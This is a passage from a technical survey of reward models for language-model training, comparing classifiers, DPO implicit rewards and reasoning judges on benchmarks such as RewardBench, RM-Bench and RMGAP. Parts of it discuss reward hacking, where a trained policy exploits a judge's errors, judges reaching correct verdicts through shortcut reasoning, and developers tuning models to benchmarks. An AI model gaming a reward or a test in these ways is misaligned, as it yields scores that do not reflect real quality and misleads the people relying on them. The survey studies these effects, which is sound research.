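Stronger models also gain less from reasoning. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate without it in five of the six formats on *RewardBench*. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of AI agents that operate computers, reports that extra thinking adds a few points for the weakest judge and almost nothing for the best ones. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges on images and text, found that reasoning clearly helped models with 8 billion parameters. At about 30 billion, one model showed no significant gain, and another improved on reasoning tasks but got slightly worse on open-ended ones. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025)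 bases its conclusion on Qwen3 models with only 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

### Teaching a judge to reason

The earlier comparison with classifiers showed that preference training closes most of the gap that Mahan and colleagues measured on chat. But after training on UltraInteract, judges that wrote out their reasoning kept a large advantage on the mathematics and code part of *RewardBench*.

The gain also depends on how the judge learns to reason. The best judge needed to learn from both its failed and its successful attempts. Mahan and colleagues trained another judge to imitate explanations by a model that had already seen the correct verdict. This judge matched the best judge in distribution on both training sets but scored below the untrained model on *RewardBench*.

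Mahan and colleagues suggest that these explanations were off-policy, meaning that the judge would have been unlikely to write them itself. It could learn to reproduce them on familiar pairs, but on new tasks its reasoning would become unlike anything in its training. Alternatively, the judge may have learned to defend a verdict rather than reach one, because the explanations were written to justify a known answer. Both hypotheses make similar predictions here, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

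A further experiment varied the source of the reasoning used to train the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that learned to imitate reasoning with correct verdicts. Each source supplied only the first round of reasoning, and the judge generated the later rounds itself. For most sources, Mahan and colleagues list three unlabelled pairs of scores, which is consistent with three successive rounds. All scores are percentages from 32 votes.

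| Source of the first reasoning | UltraFeedback | *RewardBench* |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own starting model | 68.6, 67.7, 67.4 | 77.3, 77.6, 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.5, 70.1, 69.6 | 77.1, 68.8, 63.4 |
| GPT-4 | 62.9, 68.6, 71.7 | 69.6, 75.6, 78.3 |
| GPT-4 in every round | 62.6 | 70.5 |

The GPT-4 results fit the off-policy hypothesis. Imitating GPT-4 made the judge worse, and training on its own reasoning afterwards more than made up the loss. The Llama-3.1-70B results do not fit, because the judge started well but lost almost 14 points on *RewardBench* as it moved to its own reasoning. Mahan and colleagues describe this only as somewhat worse generalization. Unfamiliar reasoning can evidently harm the judge, but something else must also affect how well it generalizes.

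Imitation also did badly in a larger study of creative writing. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt and labelled the one with more votes as preferred. They balanced the pairs so that the longer story won about half the time, and trained judges on 43,827 of them. The best answer-only judge and the best classifier both agreed with about 78% of the labels on 2,480 newer pairs. Judges that first imitated explanations by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached only 72%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the choice of test pairs is unlikely to explain the difference. The reasoning judges improved with size, up to 74%, while the answer-only judges hardly changed.

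Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, 2026) used stories from the same collection and got the opposite result with a different training method. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter answer-only judge on the Reddit votes, and it agreed with 79% of the held-out labels. They then had it relabel about 22,000 other pairs and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its choices. They compared several methods for a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, using 1,000 validation pairs.

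| Training of the 4B reasoning judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Imitating its own correct reasoning | 60.7% |
| Imitating the reasoning of Qwen3-32B | 64.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.2% |

The reinforcement learning method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each pair, the judge wrote eight analyses, each ending in a verdict. A correct verdict earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, then makes the analyses that scored above average more likely. Unlike imitation, it penalizes reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict. It also keeps sampling new analyses from the current judge (on-policy training). *J1* (2025) likewise reports that its judge, trained by reinforcement learning, outperforms judges trained by imitation or by DPO on a fixed set of judgments.

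Raychev and colleagues added a bonus when the judge was right in both orders of the two stories. They later noticed that it had almost no effect, because it doubled every correct reward in a group and dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the doubling.

Judges trained this way were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the answer-only judges learned by ordinary next-token prediction, so the two groups differed in training method as well as form of output, as Raychev and colleagues acknowledge. The labels also came from a model, and matching its choices is a different task from predicting readers' votes. The study therefore doesn't overturn the *LitBench* result, although it makes imitation a likely reason that reasoning did poorly there. When the same judges were used to train other models, the answer-only judges usually did better.

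### Tasks where reasoning helps

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) gives a more closely matched comparison, broken down by task. It trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning on about 420,000 preference pairs. It also trained answer-only judges from the same starting models on the same data. The table gives accuracy in percent, with one verdict per pair. The first four rows are parts of *RewardBench*, and PandaLM is a test set with human labels.

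| Test | 7B answer-only | 7B reasoning | 32B answer-only | 32B reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Hard chat | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Mathematics and code | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| PandaLM | 70.3 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 78.8 |

Only mathematics and code show a large gain from written reasoning at both model sizes. The 4-point loss on hard chat at 32B could be noise, because that part of *RewardBench* has 456 pairs and the difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points. All the judges started from models that already reasoned at length, which may have put the answer-only versions at a disadvantage. Even so, the answer-only versions did about as well as the reasoning versions on chat and safety.

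Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy on mathematics. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small judges that check one answer at a time, with a limit of either 10 or 8,192 tokens. With the higher limit, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems. Its new errors were concentrated on solutions with plausible steps and a wrong final answer, where the judge followed the solution's reasoning and accepted its conclusion. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, the higher limit raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%. Reasoning seems to help when the judge works out the answer itself and to mislead it when it only follows the given solution.

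In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction more directly. They prepared two kinds of reasoning for a judge to imitate. "Breadth" reasoning merges several independent assessments into one list of criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. "Depth" reasoning first solves the user's problem and then judges the responses against that solution. They trained judges from Qwen3-8B-Base on 9,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on 21,000 pairs, and averaged the judges' accuracy over five benchmarks.

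| Reasoning | Preference, after imitation | Correctness, after imitation | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Breadth for preference, depth for correctness | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

After imitation, breadth reasoning helped on preference tasks and hurt on correctness tasks, while depth reasoning did the reverse. After reinforcement learning, the depth judge caught up with the breadth judge on preference, but the breadth judge was still about 5 points behind unstructured reasoning on correctness, so listing more criteria is evidently a poor substitute for solving the problem. The comparison had no answer-only judge, so it shows which kind of reasoning works better but not whether a preference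 judge needs reasoning at all.

There is little evidence that written reasoning makes generative judges of creative writing more accurate. Fein and colleagues compared features of judges' explanations with the accuracy of their verdicts. Discussing the plot had the strongest association, with accuracy 14.8% higher, but most features had little relation to accuracy. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 language models as untrained judges of writing and found an average accuracy of 53.9%. The correlation between a model's reasoning ability and its accuracy was only 0.08. A correlation over so few models is very imprecise, but it gives no sign that models with stronger reasoning judge writing more accurately.

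Law, where claims can be checked against rules and facts, looks more like mathematics. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, found that turning on a model's reasoning mode usually improved its judgments. The language the model reasoned in made no consistent difference.

Some recent judges are designed to reason only on pairs that need it. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) runs the judge five times in parallel and starts longer reasoning if agreement falls below a threshold of 0.8. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) trains one model to give both quick and reasoned judgments. Both designs make sense given the results above, but quick verdicts may disagree because the choice is a matter of taste, which longer reasoning won't settle.

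### Classifiers that read the reasoning

A hybrid judge writes an analysis and then uses a linear head, like a classifier's, to turn it into a score. This keeps information that would be lost if the judge wrote its verdict as a word or a round number.

The effect of written analysis depends on its quality. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) gave classifiers critiques written by other language models. On the mathematics and code part of *RewardBench*, a classifier built on LLaMA-7B scored 54.5% without critiques, 75.0% with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo and 43.1% with critiques by a small Llama 2 chat model. Without critiques, the same classifier scored only 20% on ordinary chat, far below chance, so the figures should be treated with some caution.

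Critique-out-Loud (2024) combines the critic and the classifier in one model. It trains the model to imitate a stronger model's critiques while training a head with the Bradley-Terry loss. *MM-RLHF* (2025) applies a similar joint loss to images and text. Training on the annotators' short comments gave no significant improvement, so *MM-RLHF* expanded the comments first. In both designs, the model learns how to reason by imitation, whether or not that reasoning helps the head.

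Lee and colleagues connect the two more closely in a hybrid called LatentRM. One copy of the model, the generator, assesses and scores all the responses in writing, as their generative judge does. A second copy, with a linear head, reads this text and computes its own score from the hidden representation just before each written score. Training tries to maximize

E[log p(correct ranking | responses, reasoning)],

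where the average E runs over reasoning that the generator samples, and p is the probability that the head's scores give to the annotators' ranking. For two responses, p is the Bradley-Terry probability. The head learns by ordinary gradient descent. The generator writes eight analyses for each prompt, and training makes an analysis more likely if it led the head to a higher log p than the average of the eight. Reasoning earns its reward by helping the head, even if the scores written in the text are wrong.

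The probability of the correct ranking is an average over all possible reasoning, so the ideal objective would be log E[p]. LatentRM instead maximizes E[log p], which is much easier to compute. This is a lower bound on the ideal objective because the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average.

Lee and colleagues compared LatentRM with their classifier, their generative judge and a simpler hybrid, all trained from the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same data. The simpler hybrid rewards the generator for accurate written scores and trains the head separately.

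| Judge | In distribution, Kendall's τ | *RM-Bench* | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.718 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Generative judge | 0.611 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Simpler hybrid | 0.756 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 0.759 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

Both hybrids combine the classifier's strength on in-distribution data with the generative judge's strength on *RM-Bench*, and they beat both the classifier and the generative judge on PPE Correctness. Critique-out-Loud, built on a 27-billion-parameter model with other data, scored 62.4% on PPE Correctness. Most of LatentRM's advantage comes from adding a head that reads the reasoning. The new objective adds 1.1 points on *RM-Bench* and 0.2 on PPE, but these gains could be due to chance because Lee and colleagues trained each judge once. The head seems to use the reasoning and not just copy the written scores, because it often ranked responses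 correctly when those scores were wrong.

The hybrids did not help everywhere. On the instruction-following part of PPE, LatentRM scored 55.4% and the plain classifier 64.1%. The classifier was also better on in-distribution safety pairs.

Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, reach a related objective for a judge without a head. The judge writes its thoughts about one response, and a follow-up question asks whether the response is good. The probability of "Yes" is the score for that line of thought. If p_A and p_B are the average scores for A and B over all possible thoughts, then

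P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

Feng and colleagues estimate the gradient from samples because LatentRM's lower bound does not work here. The judge generates reasoning for each response separately, so an average appears in the denominator too, and taking the logarithm inside that average would move the estimate in the wrong direction. Each update raises log p_A and lowers log p_B, and both changes are scaled by p_B / (p_A + p_B), the probability that the judge currently assigns to the wrong ordering.

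Suppose four thoughts about A give "Yes" probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and those about B average 0.3. Then p_A is 0.5, the judge prefers A with probability 0.625, and the multiplier is 0.375. The thoughts about A get shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the update, so the ones that best supported the right verdict influence it most.

An experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct shows what each part contributes. The table gives accuracy in percent on pairs from HH-RLHF, from an instruction-following dataset and from mathematics problems.

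| Judge | HH-RLHF | Instruction-following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Classifier that reads untrained reasoning | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
| Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |
| The same without the multiplier | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |

Adding the untrained model's reasoning to a classifier changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training the reasoning helped more, but with 784 to 1,000 test pairs per dataset, only the gain on mathematics is about twice its standard error. The method also beat the other judges with three other starting models, so the gains are less likely to be due to chance.

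Reasoning judges trained with GRPO did much worse than plain classifiers in this study. One built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 53.7% on mathematics, compared with 85.4% for Feng and colleagues' own method. They blame the right-or-wrong reward, which they say ignores the structure of preference data. But Lee and colleagues used a similar reward based on ranking, and their generative judge reached 90.9% on the mathematics part of *RM-Bench*. The near-chance score on school mathematics is more likely due to a problem with these training runs or their output format than to a general weakness of the reward.

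### Whether the reasoning is sound

A judge can pick the right response for a bad reason. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often judges give the same reasons as people. They took comparisons from HelpSteer3, where annotators had explained their choices, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, concrete points. Each judge listed its five main reasons, and another model matched each reason to at most one human point. The score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of human points that the judge recovered.

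The best of 19 recent models scored only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models correctly preferred the second response. o3's reasoning cited the first response's failure to keep to the limit and include the product's name, while o3-mini's cited as strengths the second response's emoji and its heading, which merely claimed that the ads were within the limit.

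A judge's reasoning may still be sound when its consistency is low. Two careful people may prefer the same response for different reasons, and a judge limited to five reasons cannot match every point in a seven-point explanation. Wang, Liu and colleagues call a correct verdict with mismatched reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training to protect other goals, and the consistency measure does not test for such behavior.

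The training experiment is stronger evidence of a problem. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts lowered consistency from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 pairs and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. A separate model labelled flaws in the judge's reasons, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%. A reward for correct verdicts is the same whether the judge checks the evidence or uses an easier cue that leads to the same choice.

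Wang, Liu and colleagues then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a measure of how well the judge's reasons matched the human ones, with extra credit for putting the matching reasons first. Consistency rose to 0.37 on HelpSteer3 pairs, but only to 0.25 on creative writing, and one-sided praise nearly disappeared. For a judge built on Qwen3-30B-A3B, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. Both judges trained on the same pairs, but the more accurate one also learned from the annotators' explanations, so the gains may have come from better reasoning habits, extra information about the labels, or both. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own analysis.

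## All three kinds among released models

Benchmark tables score many released judges on the same pairs, so a developer choosing one to download can compare them directly. The tables are much weaker evidence about how the three kinds of judge compare, because different groups trained the models on different data. A classifier may beat an implicit reward because of how it computes its score, or because of its training data, size or starting model.

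Few benchmarks include all three kinds. *RMGAP*, published in May 2026, scores 24 judges, including two DPO models.

### Matching a response to a request

*RMGAP* tests whether a judge changes its preference to suit what the user asked for. It has 1,097 items, each built in four steps.

1. They took a prompt from a public dataset of chat, writing, reasoning or safety questions.
2. Language models wrote four responses in different styles. A style is a level from 1 to 5 on each of five scales (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure), and any two of the four styles differ by at least 8 levels in total.
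3. A model read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation that calls for that response.
4. A model paraphrased each new prompt twice.

One item starts from the question of what armed robbery is. The first response is a terse legal definition, matched to a prompt from someone preparing documents for a criminal case. Another is long and chatty, matched to a prompt from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. For each prompt, the matching response counts as better than the other three, so an item's 12 prompts give 36 pairs.

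Random guessing scores 50% on pairs and 25% at picking the best of four. A judge that ignored the prompt would also score exactly 50% on pairs, because it would rank A above B both when the user wanted A and when the user wanted B. A general bias toward long or polished answers, which can raise scores on other benchmarks, therefore doesn't help here.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The Qwen3-235B judge ranked all four responses at once, and the Qwen2.5-7B judge scored each response by the probability it assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the response was good.

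| Judge | Kind | Pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Classifier | 69.97 | 49.16 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 | Generative | 69.77 | 49.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Generative | 66.81 | 43.82 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Classifier | 62.68 | 39.26 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit reward | 55.38 | 31.07 |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | Implicit reward | 54.48 | 29.91 |

The best classifier and the best generative judge performed about equally well. Their scores differ by 0.2 points, and the standard error would be about 1.4 points even if each item counted as a single independent observation. The classifier is much smaller and was much more consistent. It ranked the four responses identically under all three phrasings of a prompt 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B.

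The generative judges in this test were ordinary chat models prompted to give only a verdict, so the results are a poor guide to judges that have had preference training or that reason first. Accuracy also depended heavily on how a judge reported its verdict. When the same models gave each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10, they got between 30% and 58% of pairs right. A judge can fall below chance because *RMGAP* counts ties as errors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 30% right, so if it was right on at least half of the pairs it scored differently, it must have tied on at least 40% of all pairs.

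The test may also favour some generative judges, because it evaluates DeepSeek-V3.2 and several Qwen models on items that DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Qwen model vetted. The vetting included rating how strongly each prompt favoured its intended response.

Both DPO models score only about 5 points above chance. In the closest comparison, between the two Tulu 3 models, which share a backbone, the classifier scores 7.3 points higher than the DPO model. That is a large difference for this test, but the two models may also differ in training data and settings. The DPO models kept the same ranking across phrasings 56% and 59% of the time, about as often as the best classifier, so instability does not explain their low scores.

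One possible explanation is the subtraction of the reference model's log-probability. An ordinary chat model already assigns a higher probability to a legal definition after a lawyer's request than after a youth worker's. The subtraction removes that information and leaves only what DPO training changed, which may have little to do with matching style to request. There is some support for this from another judge in the same test, which scored 61.3% using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's token probabilities with no reference model, weighted so heavily towards the start that only the first few dozen tokens counted. But Qwen is a different language model, so scoring the Tulu DPO model with and without its reference model would test the explanation more directly.

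### DPO models on RewardBench

In 2024, *RewardBench* made the first broad comparison of released DPO models with classifiers. The DPO models did well on easy chat, where the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 DPO model scored 97.5% and the leading classifier, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 96.9%. On hard chat, the Tulu model scored 60.5% and ArmoRM scored 76.8%.

DPO models trailed classifiers most on test sets from older preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries. Among the 20 best open models, DPO models scored between 48% and 56% on these sets and classifiers between 71% and 75%. Some classifiers elsewhere in the benchmark had been trained on data from the same datasets, but the Starling classifiers had not, and the larger of them still scored 71.4%.

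This gap of about 20 points is far wider than the 3 points Lin and colleagues found on unfamiliar preference datasets when both judges were trained on the same data. Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the released models other than the kind of judge.

An obvious possible explanation is that developers made these DPO models to chat. They would normally choose the data, settings and final checkpoint by how well the model writes, and the implicit reward is a by-product that they may never check. Choices made for chat can considerably change how the model judges responses. Two versions of Zephyr-7B differ only in how their developers filtered UltraFeedback, yet they scored 74.3% and 61.0% on safety. A developer of classifiers would notice a drop like that, because a classifier is built only to judge.

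DPO models also become less accurate when they are scored without the correct reference model. *RewardBench* tested 14 of them with no reference model, choosing whichever response had the higher probability under the DPO model. Accuracy fell for all 14, by 4.5 to 18.0 points and by 11.6 on average. The losses were mostly on safety and hard chat, and accuracy on mathematics and code barely changed for most models. Using a similar but incorrect reference model lowered accuracy further, to about chance.

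Developers do not always say which reference model they used. Qwen's developers did not for the Qwen1.5 chat models, which had odd results. Without a reference model, the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 53.6% to 89.4% on easy chat but lost about 30 points on hard chat and 28 on safety. The reference model in the test evidently helped with hard chat and safety, but it may not have been the one Qwen's developers used. A released DPO model can therefore score low because its reference model is undocumented, as well as because it judges poorly.

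*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) ranks classifiers and generative judges in its main table, and uses DPO models instead as starting points for new classifiers. Classifiers built on the Tulu 3 8B model averaged 68.2% when they started from the version before its DPO stage and 68.7% when they started from the version after it, so DPO training made almost no difference to how well the model served as a base.

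### How the order changes with the benchmark

The ranking of classifiers and generative judges depends heavily on the benchmark. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares many of both on three benchmarks. The paper's own judge, BR-RM, reasons in two turns. It first picks up to three criteria that matter for the pair and lists possible problems with each response, then rereads the responses in light of those problems and gives its verdict. RMB, the third benchmark, covers 49 everyday uses of language models. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the judges.

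| Judge | Kind | *RewardBench* | *RM-Bench* | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Classifier | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Classifier | 93.8 | 67.3 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 |
| RRM-32B | Reasoning | 91.2 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 |

The 70-billion-parameter classifier, which is five times as large as BR-RM, leads it by 3.0 points on *RewardBench* but trails it by 15.0 on *RM-Bench*. Jiao and colleagues took most of the other judges' scores from earlier papers, so small differences in the table may come from differences in testing, but a reversal this large is unlikely to.

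Models of equal size can also rank differently on different benchmarks. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge that lists the differences between two responses, turns the important ones into criteria and then decides. It scored 86.1% on *RewardBench* and 76.1% on *RM-Bench*. ArmoRM, a classifier of the same size, scored 90.4% and 67.7%.

ArmoRM's results by subject show where the reversal comes from. It scored 97.3% on the mathematics and code part of *RewardBench*, but only 57.5% on mathematics and 53.1% on code in *RM-Bench*. A model that reliably found errors in mathematics and code should not score so close to chance on a second test of the same skill. A likely reason for the drop in mathematics is that right and wrong solutions are formatted differently in *RewardBench*, whereas style does not help on average in *RM-Bench*.

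The *RM-Bench* gap also depends partly on which classifiers are in the table. None that Jiao and colleagues list exceeds 70.9%, but the multilingual *HelpSteer3-Preference* classifier reached 82.4%. Better training data can evidently close most of the 15-point gap without changing the kind of judge.

On very hard mathematics, reasoning judges have a clearer lead. *Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,740 answers by reasoning models to 204 competition-level problems, half of them correct, and had judges mark each answer right or wrong. Judges that did not reason at length scored 55.1% to 69.1%, while existing models that did scored 73.7% to 78.7%. Zhou and colleagues set each classifier's cut-off between right and wrong to maximise its accuracy, which helped the classifiers. However, the test involves marking single answers, and a classifier trained on pairs never had to learn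 a fixed cut-off.

### Starting model, training data and size

Malik and colleagues also measured how much classifiers vary. They trained 120 with different starting models, data and training settings, and reported the best run for each combination of starting model and data. Each test item has one correct response and three incorrect ones (except in one category with several correct answers), so chance is 25%.

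| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before DPO | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

These are all classifiers of about the same size, yet their scores range from 62.0% to 73.3%. An 11-point gap between two released judges of different kinds could therefore come entirely from their starting models and data. Size mattered less, as replacing the 8-billion-parameter Llama with the 70-billion-parameter version raised the average from 72.8% to 76.1%.

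A classifier's strengths also depend on its training data. Classifiers built on the Tulu model before DPO scored 93.7% on spotting off-topic answers and 62.9% on spotting factual errors when trained on the Skywork data, compared with 71.3% and 74.3% when trained on the Tulu data. Which dataset scores higher overall therefore depends on how much of the benchmark tests each skill.

Even two classifiers from the same family can rank in a different order on different benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Llama-3.1-8B scores higher than the version built on Qwen3-8B on *RewardBench 2* (84.1% to 78.4%), but lower on *RMGAP* (68.0% to 70.0%).

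### Overlap between training and test data

A released judge may have trained on the benchmark's prompts or even its answers. *RewardBench* takes its chat pairs from public evaluations such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and its code pairs from a public collection of correct and faulty programs. It warns that some models may have trained on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench data but does not measure how many did. *RM-Bench* reuses the same pool of prompts with new responses, so a judge that had memorised the original answers would gain much less there. Either memorisation or reliance on style would produce the kind of drop seen in ArmoRM, and the two cannot be distinguished from the scores.

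Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on it. Malik and colleagues describe the Skywork data as 80,000 existing preferences selected to produce judges that score very highly on existing benchmarks. BR-RM, the *RIGHTDIFF* judge and the first Skywork classifiers were all trained on this data. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of *RewardBench* agreed less closely for other groups' models than for their own classifiers. They see this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the first version.

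To reduce contamination, the new benchmark takes about 70% of its prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. The prompts were also checked for overlap with 20 common evaluations. Leading judges score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original, but contamination may explain little of that drop. A judge that is right on 90% of pairs would pick the best of four responses only 73% of the time if its three comparisons were independent. Many of the new questions are also harder.

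*RMGAP* also starts from public prompts, but language models rewrote every prompt and generated every response. The seven models that wrote this text include some from late 2025, after most of the tested classifiers were released, so those classifiers are unlikely to have trained on its pairs. Contamination is therefore a less likely explanation for the DPO models' poor results, though two chat models are a small sample of DPO-trained models.

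## From held-out accuracy to training a model with the judge

The judge that is more accurate on held-out pairs does not always train the better model. The more accurate judge did so in the one trial that trained a model with both a classifier and an implicit reward. Accuracy predicted the better model much less reliably in trials of generative judges, where the result also depended on who or what evaluated the trained model.

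### Why the distribution moves

At each step, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the judge scores or compares them, and training makes the favored ones more likely. Each step changes the policy's responses slightly, and after several hundred steps they may look little like the judge's training data. Training also tends to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. If the judge overrates some kind of response, the policy writes more of it, and the judge's scores rise while real quality falls.

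*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the problem statistically. Developers usually fit a classifier to responses from the starting policy. If the classifier cannot represent people's preferences exactly, the best fit to those responses is not the best fit to the policy's later responses, and more labels on the old ones do not help. One remedy is to keep updating the judge during training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapted a classifier to the policy's latest responses, and the policy improved faster.

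Accuracy on a public dataset can be misleading even before the policy has changed. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five classifiers to guide the same policy, a version of Pythia-2.8B. The training pair came from the policy itself for some prompts and from UltraFeedback for the rest. ArmoRM, a released classifier, labelled every pair in place of human annotators.

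| Share of training prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

The classifier that scored highest on UltraFeedback scored lowest on the policy's responses, which it would have to judge in training. An even mixture scored only 0.4 points lower on UltraFeedback and 5.3 points higher on those responses.

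A judge can remain reliable as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge's rewards with an answer key for all 25,600 responses that a small policy wrote during training. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy did not learn to inflate its score. However, the run lasted only 100 steps, and some of the failures described below took several hundred to appear.

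### Training with a classifier or an implicit reward

Lin and colleagues tested whether the classifier's better generalization matters in training. They trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback with DPO, which gave them a starting policy and an implicit reward, and trained a separate classifier on the same data. The policy then wrote responses to new prompts, either the implicit reward or the classifier labelled them, and DPO trained the policy on the resulting pairs. They ran two rounds with each judge. The table shows how often the policy's answers beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions, after a correction for length.

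| Judge | Original model | After first DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The two rounds added 3.8 points with the classifier and 1.0 with the implicit reward, which matches the two judges' accuracy ranking. But the trial covers one small model, and Lin and colleagues do not report the spread between runs. The implicit reward also came from the model the policy started from, so its labels may have repeated preferences the policy had already learned. A separately trained DPO model might have been a better judge.

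Accuracy also helped predict training results in a larger trial that compared classifiers with each other. LMArena had nine released classifiers pick from 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then used DPO to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each classifier's choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes between the resulting models. Accuracy on human preferences predicted these votes better than the other measures LMArena tried. A classifier's accuracy in its weaker categories was a better predictor than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. With only nine classifiers, a 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.96.

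Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the original Llama, though by less than the margin of error. All the responses came from the original model, so this trial tested how well the classifiers chose among fixed responses, not how well they worked as the policy changed.

### Training with a classifier or a generative judge

Lee and colleagues used each judge from their accuracy comparison to train a copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with reinforcement learning for 100 steps. The judges included LatentRM, the hybrid that scores responses after reading written reasoning. Another language model, Qwen3.7-plus, then compared the trained policies' answers to 200 prompts from each of the judges' five datasets. The table gives the length-corrected win rate of the policy trained with LatentRM.

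| Opponent | LatentRM policy's win rate |
|---|---|
| Policy trained with the classifier | 58.5% |
| Untrained policy | 56.9% |
| Policy trained with the simpler hybrid | 52.0% |
| Policy trained with the generative judge | 51.5% |

The standard error is about 1.6 points, so the LatentRM policy was clearly better than the classifier's but not distinguishable from the generative judge's. Lee and colleagues did not report a direct comparison of the other two policies. If the Bradley-Terry model holds for these win rates, the generative judge's policy would beat the classifier's about 57% of the time. The classifier's policy did no better against LatentRM's than the untrained policy did, so training with the classifier seems to have achieved little.

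Held-out accuracy would not have settled which judge to train with, because the generative judge had beaten the classifier on *RM-Bench* but not in distribution or on PPE Correctness. The test prompts came from the datasets on which the classifier had been more accurate, so unfamiliar prompts are an unlikely cause of the reversal. The policy's new responses may have misled the classifier. The evaluator may also have shared preferences with the generative judge, since both are Qwen models that judge in text. There was only one run per judge.

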